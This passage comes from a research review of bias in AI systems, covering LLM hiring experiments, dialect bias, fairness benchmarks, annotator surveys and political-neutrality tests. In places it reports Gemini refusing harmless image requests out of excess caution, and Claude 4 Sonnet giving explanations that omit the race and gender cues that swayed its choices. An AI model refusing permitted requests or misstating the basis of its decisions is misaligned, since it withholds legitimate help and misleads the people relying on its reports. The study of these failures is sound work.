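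Other studies also disagree about which applicants models favour. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a large experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical. Testing for race or gender alone could miss that combination. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) reports that medium-sized open models tested on 332,044 Indian job advertisements favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs.

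### Results for newer models

Gao and colleagues' study is the most useful for comparing models over time, because they gave every model the same task. The models they tested date from May 2023 to April 2026. The table shows the gap in interview rates, in percentage points, for six of them.

| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 in favour of white names | 1.9 in favour of men |
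| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black names | 2.1 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 in favour of Black names | 0.2 in favour of women |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant under a stricter test that corrects for the number of models. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women.

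Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the prejudice in the pretraining data and then moved models towards neutrality. A reversal is plausible, since Gadhia and colleagues found that each post-training step made OLMo 3 write about women more often. But Gao and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, and their evidence of a reversal comes from a single model from 2023. The evidence for a move towards neutrality is even weaker, because it comes mainly from OpenAI's models. Other recent models, such as Zhipu's GLM-5.1, still favoured Black names.

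The study's prompt was also much simpler than a real hiring process, with a short profile and no instruction to avoid discrimination. The researchers turned off the GPT-5 model's hidden reasoning, and many of the models tested were smaller, cheaper versions. A larger model that reasons before answering might behave differently.

### Instructions compared with internal edits

An employer could tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests like those in earlier research, the instructions kept the gap between interview rates for Black and white applicants below two percentage points in the four open models.

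The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, while keeping the same instructions against discrimination. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when the details were about Meta. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

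The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black and female applicants. Deleting Meta's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which Karvonen and Marks suspected was the cause, made little difference. The instructions against discrimination cannot be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction without them.

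The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's explanations never mentioned race or gender and gave only ordinary reasons, such as experience.

Removing names does not completely remove bias. In Rozado's CV study, replacing names with neutral labels and balancing the labels between the sexes produced equal selection rates. But real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous résumés, the open models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory.

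The researchers' alternative to instructions was a form of concept erasure that changes the model's internal activity while it reads. They first calculated the average activity for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference to find a gender direction. They did the same for race. At every word and in every layer, a program then moves the activity to a neutral position along each direction:

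*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the original activity, *u* is the direction, with length one, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 for men and −1 for women, the program would set the position to 1 for everybody. The older method of setting it to zero badly damaged some of the models, probably because zero can lie far from any position that normally occurs.

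This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test on the open models, and usually to below one. It also worked for the university clues, even though the researchers had calculated the directions from artificial examples with names and explicit descriptions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two sizes of Gemma 3.

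Karvonen and Marks make a good case that editing a model is more reliable than giving it instructions, but a company that rents a commercial model cannot edit it. Their tests also lacked detailed job descriptions, which might have given the models more than a name to judge candidates by.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Applicants can also reveal their background through the way they write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge a speaker who uses two different dialects. The researchers gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in Standard American English:

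- "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"
- "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"

The prompts never mentioned race. For each text, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the writer. They used 2,019 tweets with translations, and unpaired tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

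When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive descriptions, such as "brilliant". But the models' strongest associations with writers of African-American English were all negative, including "lazy". On average, their associations with the dialect were more negative than any of people's stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments, including those from the 1930s. Tests with Appalachian English and with error-filled text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the result.

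The associations affected decisions in invented scenarios. The models matched writers of African-American English with less prestigious jobs. When a tweet was the only evidence in a criminal trial, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African-American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. When defendants were guilty of murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of those who wrote in African-American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in Standard American English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures show that dialect can sway a model, but not how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

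Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, whose post-training included human ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words associated with African Americans rose from 0.2 to 1.0. For words associated with writers of the dialect, it stayed at about −1. The gap widened because the open stereotypes became more favourable while the hidden ones stayed about the same. The researchers think this happened because developers train models not to insult groups by name but do not include examples that teach them to treat dialects equally.

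The newest model in the study was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so the results may not apply to current models. Later models' preference for Black names doesn't show whether they do, because a model can respond differently to a name and to a dialect. The preference for Howard and Morehouse graduates shows that some indirect signals of race now help an applicant, but a degree also signals education, and many readers wrongly take the dialect as a sign of a lack of education.

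### Hidden associations

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test to look for a similar contrast without using dialect. In the original test, people sort words and faces under time pressure. Someone who pairs women with "family" faster than with "career" is supposed to have an implicit bias, whatever they say they believe.

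Reaction times mean little for a language model, so the researchers had models match words instead. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes, for example, a prompt that gives the names John and Sara and asks the model to assign one to each word in a list such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most of the models followed the stereotype, although they passed tests that asked about prejudice directly. In a second task, models made decisions about two people, and the results were also stereotypical.

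The word task is weaker evidence of discrimination than the hiring tests. A person given only two names and a list of stereotypical words might also assume that the stereotype was the expected answer. Psychologists have long disagreed about what the original test measures in people. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some see implicit bias as a product of learning which things tend to occur together, rather than as a deep-seated personal prejudice. That description fits a language model well. But the decision task shows that such associations can affect a model's choices between people.

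Newer models have not clearly overcome this problem. The 2026 paper found that reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias in some cases but not in others. Karvonen and Marks similarly found that step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap in one setting but not in another. Claude 4 Sonnet also acted on race and gender without mentioning them, but it favoured the groups that the older stereotypes disparage. GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap for names, but Gao and colleagues did not test it for dialect or word associations.

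### Google's Gemini images

The best-known case of overcorrection began in February 2024, when Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Users soon shared historically inaccurate results. Gizmodo (2024) described pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to show white people. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Google stopped the feature from generating images of people about three weeks after its launch.

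Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. Gupta and Brown's pictures of scientists show that there was a real problem to correct. But Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

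He gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning made no exception for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, which led to the inaccurate historical pictures. The model also became more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

Neither reason involves filtered training data, so Raghavan's post doesn't support the claim that removing prejudiced material from the data caused the pictures. The post is a company's account of its own mistake and gives no test results. Raghavan said that Google did the tuning when it built the feature on top of an existing image model, Imagen 2, but did not explain how the tuning worked. The only immediate change he announced was to switch off images of people, and he promised extensive testing and significant improvements before Google turned them back on.

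### When groups should be treated differently

Gemini's tuning took a rule that suits requests for images of an unspecified football player and applied it to requests for a German soldier of the 1940s. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of fairness encourage this mistake. A model could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 earlier language-model benchmarks they reviewed by treating all groups the same. Their own benchmarks also test difference awareness, a model's ability to treat groups differently where the facts or the law call for it.

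One question is about a clothing shop that bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. The model has to say which item the shop may forbid a job applicant to wear: a baseball cap, a hijab, or either. The correct answer is the baseball cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice. A model that treats the two items alike for the sake of fairness therefore answers incorrectly.

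The researchers wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. Four sets are factual and cover religion, occupations, discrimination law and asylum. The other four depend on value judgments, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a man failed to understand a discussion if he is in a wheelchair than if he has a briefcase. Someone with different values could reasonably reject those answers.

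Two scores measure different mistakes:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by the same number plus the cases where the model distinguishes between groups that it should treat the same.

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 / (600 + 200) = 75%. Random guessing would give about 33% on both.

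Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on two popular fairness tests, but rarely exceeded 75% on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but no better difference awareness. Stronger models may therefore not solve the problem, although this comparison covers only ten models, all now old.

The researchers then added four published debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models. One instruction stated that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. Difference awareness fell in almost every case. Some models had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation, but with the instruction added, they said neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because the instructions made models more willing to grant that one group had a stronger claim.

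The largest drops were on the questions about values, where a changed answer is not necessarily worse. A model that stops recommending extra efforts to recruit Black managers, for example, has switched sides in a political dispute. The drops on factual questions are clearer evidence of harm to truthfulness. But they come only from instructions in the prompt, so they do not show that filtering or rebalancing the training data would have the same effect. The questions were also multiple-choice and mostly about the United States, and the legal set consisted of 66 scenarios in many wordings.

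When Wang and colleagues instructed models to pay more attention to differences between groups, the models recognised more real differences but also drew more distinctions where they should have treated people the same.

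## Surveys of who finds what harmful or slanted

Someone has to choose the correct answers for a fairness test that asks about values, and people have to label examples to train a toxicity classifier. Surveys show that people disagree about both the answers and the labels. What someone labels as harmful depends partly on their attitudes and background. The fairness criterion people prefer varies with the country, the decision being made and how researchers ask the question. Whether a chatbot seems politically neutral depends largely on how the tester defines neutrality.

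### Attitudes and toxicity labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had 641 people in the United States rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African-American English, and five contained swearwords but no prejudice. The participants also answered questionnaires about their attitudes and politics.

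The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A dash means the researchers reported no significant relationship.

| Annotator's attitude | Prejudiced posts, rated as racist | Posts in African-American English, rated as racist | Posts with swearwords, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
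| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Annotators' scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the prejudiced posts (0.574² ≈ 0.33). Some of this relationship is nearly true by definition. The questionnaire measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Someone who agrees with a statement is unlikely to call it racist. The annotators' race made less difference. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators gave the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 and white annotators 3.59.

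For African-American English, the correlations were tiny. In a second experiment, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservative annotators did find posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist, but some of those posts also contained swearwords or slurs, so the annotators may have been reacting to more than the dialect. Black and white participants in the first experiment did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts, so hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to stop classifiers from flagging the dialect. Telling annotators which dialect they were reading had a clearer effect in the 2019 study of dialect and hate speech.

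Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective API, the classifier behind several of the filtering experiments. For prejudiced posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.056). Both correlations are weak, so the scores were a poor guide to how either group rated these posts.

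Developers can make labels more consistent by choosing annotators who think alike, and some hate speech datasets were labeled by people selected for their liberal views. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and anyone who rejects those views has little reason to accept the labels as neutral.

### What a majority vote discards

Developers often combine several people's ratings into one label by majority vote. Suppose ten people rate a joke about an ethnic group. The three raters who belong to that group find it harmful, and the other seven don't. The joke is labeled "harmless", so a classifier trained on that label learns nothing about their objection.

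A single case like this could be a coincidence. There are 120 ways to pick three people out of ten, so if three raters had objected at random, the chance of getting exactly these three is 1 in 120. If the same thing happens with a second joke, the chance of both is 1 in 14,400. After a few more jokes, coincidence is no longer plausible, but the majority vote still labels every joke harmless.

When a majority vote decides the label, hiring more raters makes a minority's objections less likely to prevail. Suppose 30% of the public belongs to a group whose members all object to a joke, and nobody else does. With three randomly chosen raters, there is a 22% chance that at least two belong to the group and the joke is labeled "harmful". With a hundred raters, the chance that the group has a majority is practically zero. A group that makes up 13% of the public would win a vote among three raters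 only about 5% of the time.

Developers can keep more information by recording the share of raters who objected (30%), or the share in each group (100% and 0%), but they still have to decide whether to remove the joke. The agreement among the three who objected shows that they see something the others do not, but it doesn't prove them right. They may recognise an old slander that the others have never heard, or they may all have misunderstood the punchline. A developer would have to ask for their reasons to find out whose judgement is sounder.

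Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to study who finds what harmful. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, but this one had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 careless raters, leaving 104 raters, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Raters answered 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" meant that they considered the conversation unsafe.

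About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. A company that replaced its experts with a majority vote would have let through many more of these conversations. The experts' labels are not a neutral standard, because the same experts write the company's rating guidelines. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so people would probably disagree less about ordinary ones.

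Latino raters agreed most among themselves by one measure, and white raters did by two others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with ratings that people in India and the United States gave to 990 other conversations. It found that the effect of a rater's race or ethnicity depended on their gender and on how severe the content was. A developer who balances raters by race and by gender separately could therefore still miss the views of, say, Black women. But dividing 104 people even by just ethnicity and age leaves only about seven in each combination, so estimates for these groups are uncertain.

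Both of these American samples also leave out prejudices that matter elsewhere. Sap and colleagues limited their study to the United States because attitudes to race vary so much between countries, and they suggest studying caste in India next. American annotators may not recognise a caste stereotype, so even if they all rated it harmless, that would be weak evidence that it was.

### Preferences across countries

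Post-training often relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, so the choice of raters matters there too. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own questions, some about values or controversial topics. Up to four chatbots answered each opening question, and participants rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect". They had 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

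Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, with ratings that varied widely around an average of 54. Even people who asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, preferred different answers.

The models' rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced very different rankings.

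The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 people from their American sample, picked the model those people rated highest, and checked how well it suited the population. When only white people chose, the average result for the whole population was slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. As with the majority vote, the average did not show the minority's loss. When only men chose, the population as a whole was worse off.

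No model could have satisfied everybody. The most popular model among Americans was the favourite in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models to choose from, but people still usually preferred one of the others.

A preference also differs from a judgement about harm. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may like humanlike chatbots despite evidence that these can harm them, and that some users want an "anti-woke" chatbot that argues while others want a neutral one. Refusals clearly lowered ratings, so training only on such ratings may weaken refusals that protect third parties. The participants were all English-speaking online workers and disproportionately white, Western and educated, so even this unusually broad sample provides little evidence about people who don't use English.

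### Which fairness criterion people choose

Since the main fairness criteria conflict, some researchers have asked the public which one to use. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, argue that the right criterion for a situation is the one that matches people's idea of fairness in it. They recruited 100 American online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer.

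Each test showed ten invented people, the actual outcome for each, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose which algorithm was more discriminatory. A program selected each new test based on the participant's earlier answers, so it needed at most 20 tests to find the criterion that best fitted their choices.

| Criterion that fitted the participant's choices | Crime | Skin cancer |
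|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error rates | 0% | 3% |
| Equal share of mistakes among those flagged | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| None clearly | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had expected most people to care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the medical one. The sample was 74% liberal, compared with about a third of the American public. But politics explains little, since demographic parity also fitted 74% of the conservatives in the crime scenario.

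People may have chosen demographic parity because it is the easiest criterion to apply. They only need to count how many people of each race and sex an algorithm flags, without checking who went on to offend. One participant explained a choice with "It expected only black females to reoffend." Another wondered afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" When the screen displayed the numbers for every criterion, demographic parity still fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues call both results a majority, but 9 of 20 is less than half.

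They also asked people to choose between three algorithms that differed in accuracy. The most accurate was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, and the most equal was right for 86% of both. More people chose accuracy when the prediction concerned cancer or prison time than when it concerned flu or bail. The most equal algorithm is a case of levelling down, because it is less accurate even for women than the most accurate one.

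Other surveys reached different results. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States which fairness criterion they preferred for hiring, an art prize and an employee award. People in China most often chose equalized odds, though this varied with the scenario. People in Japan and the United States most often chose equal true positive rates, a weaker version of equalized odds. People in France most often preferred selecting the same number of people from each group, however many had applied. The researchers suggest that French experience with affirmative action may explain France's result.

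Poor understanding may explain it just as well. After explaining the criteria, the researchers asked participants eight questions to test their understanding. Only 1,533 of the 4,000 participants, including 241 of the 1,000 in France, got at least half right, and the analysis of choices includes only those 1,533. The French participants also rated all four criteria as about equally suitable, so many may have picked the simplest one or guessed. The English questionnaire printed in the paper describes the equal-ratio criterion in words that fit the equal-numbers one. If participants saw that version, its wording caused some of the confusion.

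The fairness criterion people prefer can also depend on the decision being made and the personal characteristic being considered. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) found that people judging a tool for placing donated kidneys cared most about equal accuracy and gave almost no weight to equal true positive rates, the criterion Americans preferred for hiring. In *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of credit decisions, only six participants used the same criterion or combination of criteria for every characteristic they considered. One person used a different criterion for each of four characteristics, including gender and being a foreign worker. A developer who adopts one criterion for a whole system therefore shouldn't assume that the public has endorsed it.

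### Beliefs about causes

Some disagreements about fairness come from different beliefs about the facts. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) described a hospital's cancer prediction system to 85 people, recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data science groups. In one version, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three possible final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

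When participants had no information about the separate models, or knew that both were equally accurate, they preferred a system that was equally accurate for both races. When they saw a gap in accuracy between the models, they tended to rate the system that preserved the gap as fairer. This is surprising, because the equally accurate system would have helped Race B without harming Race A. Participants may have thought that the gap reflected a real difference in how hard the cancers were to predict. The paper contradicts itself on whether people were more or less tolerant of the gap when Race B had less training data, so it gives little guidance on how to treat groups with too few examples.

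*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlaca and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in total, one on hiring and one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that either ignored people's demographic group, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged groups. The descriptions did not name any groups.

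People of every political leaning, race and gender approved of the algorithm that ignored groups and rejected the one that favoured the privileged, but they disagreed about the one that favoured the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the algorithm that ignored groups, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. For bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the racial majority. Telling participants that the field had a history of discrimination did not change their opinions.

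Lima and colleagues attribute the split to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised. If they are right, people can agree that discrimination is wrong and still disagree about whether a particular correction removes bias or adds it. Evidence could settle part of this disagreement, such as whether employers call back equally qualified applicants at different rates, but not how much a hiring program today should compensate for past discrimination.

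### Four definitions of political neutrality

Tests of political slant disagree partly because they measure different things. Some compare a model's answers with public opinion. Aroyo and colleagues describe how, in 2023, a team led by Shibani Santurkar put questions from American opinion surveys to language models and compared the answers with those of the population and of particular groups. By this measure, a model is neutral if its answers resemble the public's, so what counts as neutral changes with public opinion.

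A second approach is to give the model a political quiz. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center that places people on a line from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". A neutral model would score in the middle, but whoever writes the quiz decides where the middle is. Brookings acknowledges that such quizzes oversimplify people's views and don't capture how chatbots behave in long conversations.

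OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test closer to ordinary use. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from different political perspectives. One question about young mothers, for example, is worded as if women have been brainwashed against having children. An evaluator can check whether the model's answer shifts with the user's politics. OpenAI based the scoring on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The test therefore measures how well a model meets OpenAI's own idea of objectivity, and someone who rejects that idea could accept every result and still call the model biased.

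The fourth definition requires an answer to present arguments from both left and right. The Washington Post used this definition to test six chatbots in 2026. The test covered about 29 sensitive issues, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
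|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers and Claude in the other 57%. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. With so few questions, each answer counts for more than three percentage points, so the difference between Claude and Grok is about one answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large for one answer to explain.

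The companies' stated aims did not predict the results well. Gab says it built Arya on "Christian values and conservative principles", and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but both gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok may have learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their output. But on transgender rights, Grok took only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects deliberate tuning, but the test cannot show how xAI produced that answer. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Hindi (2026) reports the test for the University of Michigan. Ceren Budak, a researcher at the university, also draws attention to the companies' decisions.

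Whether an answer about the death penalty counts as slanted depends heavily on the definition. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek produced arguments against the death penalty, although polls have found for decades that most Americans support it. The table applies three of the definitions to possible answers.

| Definition of neutrality | Argues only against | Gives both sides, no conclusion | Gives both sides, leans in favour |
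|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides | Slanted | Neutral | Neutral |
| Resembles American opinion | Slanted | Less supportive than the public | Close to neutral |
| Stays in the political middle | Slanted | Neutral | Slanted |

OpenAI's approach would also require asking about the death penalty from several political perspectives. The one-sided answer is slanted under every definition in the table, so the finding about GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek on this issue is fairly robust. The definitions differ on what the companies should replace that answer with, which matters now that the US government wants to buy only models it considers ideologically neutral.

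Researchers could ask supporters of different parties whether an answer seems slanted. If they all see the same lean, it is hard to attribute that judgment to partisanship. But such surveys measure only perceived slant, and a reader who is wrong about the facts may see slant in an accurate answer.

Some tests combine slant with other faults. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". That figure is weak evidence of political slant, because an answer could fail for poor sourcing alone, and nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

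Requiring chatbots to present both sides is a problem when one side is wrong. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a chatbot that presented them as reasonable would mislead its users. The objection is strong for questions of fact, where a one-sided answer may be correct. It is weaker for taxes on the wealthy or government health insurance, two policies that GPT-5.5 supported, because people who accept the same facts can still disagree about them. For human rights, its strength is somewhere in between, since people also dispute what those rights include. When the six models were asked whether the United States should conquer new territory by force, Gemini's answer was the most balanced by the Post's definition, because it was the only one to include an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen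 the economy.

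## Arguments about who should set the standard of harm

Whose judgement of harm a developer should follow is a moral and political question. Surveys can measure how many people consider a text harmful, but they can't answer that question. Arguments about it can expose hidden assumptions without proving any answer correct. Some writers would give special weight to the communities at risk. Others would keep models accurate and make corrections only when using them, keep models neutral between viewpoints, or serve several standards at once. Others would first ask whether anyone should build the system.

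People who hold these different views can accept the same figures and still disagree about how to answer a request for a picture of a typical chief executive. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) quotes a figure of 5% for women's share of chief executives in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, in 2018. Women's share among all American chief executives is 33.0% in the labour figures that Zheng and colleagues used, and women make up about half of the population. A set of 20 pictures matching these figures would show one, about seven or ten women, respectively. But if "typical" means "most common", all 20 pictures should show men.

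### Special weight for affected communities

The case for this view begins with who writes on the web. Bender, Gebru and colleagues point out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that GPT-2 was trained on text from pages linked on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women and girls make up only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Harassment discourages other people from taking part in such sites, and filters remove some of what they do write. A developer who trains on the remaining text has therefore already favoured the people who find it easiest to publish.

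Bender and colleagues also argue that no definition of harm is neutral. Men and women differ in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any program that detects it will match some people's judgments and not others'. They warn of "value-lock", where a model keeps reproducing the views in its training data after social movements have changed how people speak. They want developers to choose what goes into a dataset, seek out underrepresented communities, and collect only as much text as they can document.

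*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should not make these judgements alone. It reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that about a third gave no moral reason for treating the bias as a problem. Thirty papers mentioned the unfair distribution of things like jobs or loans as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The people affected may notice what such research misses. For example, an engineer may see a high error rate in a toxicity classifier that flags African-American English, while speakers of the dialect may lose posts or start writing differently to avoid losing them.

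On this view, a developer would ask women who have been shut out of top jobs how pictures of chief executives affect them. But the women may disagree with each other, since some may want the pictures to include more women and others may want them to show how few women get the job.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò objects to how people usually put this view into practice, because those in a position to be consulted are often unlike the people they are supposed to represent. He describes a journalist who offered him a story about a poor community because he is Black, although he is also a professor and the son of skilled immigrants. He calls the result "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda.

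*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) describes a similar problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where officials introduced a program to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county said it had sought the community's views, including at six meetings about the project. The outside participants named in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The official documents do not show that the designers considered the concerns affected families had expressed to researchers.

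Táíwò still accepts that experience puts marginalised people in a better position to learn some things, and he gives the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example of how to use that knowledge. After the city changed its water source in 2014, residents noticed that the water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. Residents then worked with scientists and handed out sampling kits, and laboratory tests showed that the water contained lead and that the agency's report was wrong.

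The same division of labour would suit training data. Speakers of a dialect can report that their posts are disappearing, and researchers can test the filter. This supports giving communities the power to start an investigation and have its results acted on. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly warns of "participation-washing", where organisations invite people to take part without giving them a real say. But this division of labour does not show that a community's view of what is harmful should always prevail. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) supports a more inclusive standard, in which everyone with a stake in research on a value-laden concept helps decide which values the research uses.

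### Accurate models and separate decisions

Economists have made the most precise case against changing the model to make it fairer. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction, but not how they make it. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a general result.

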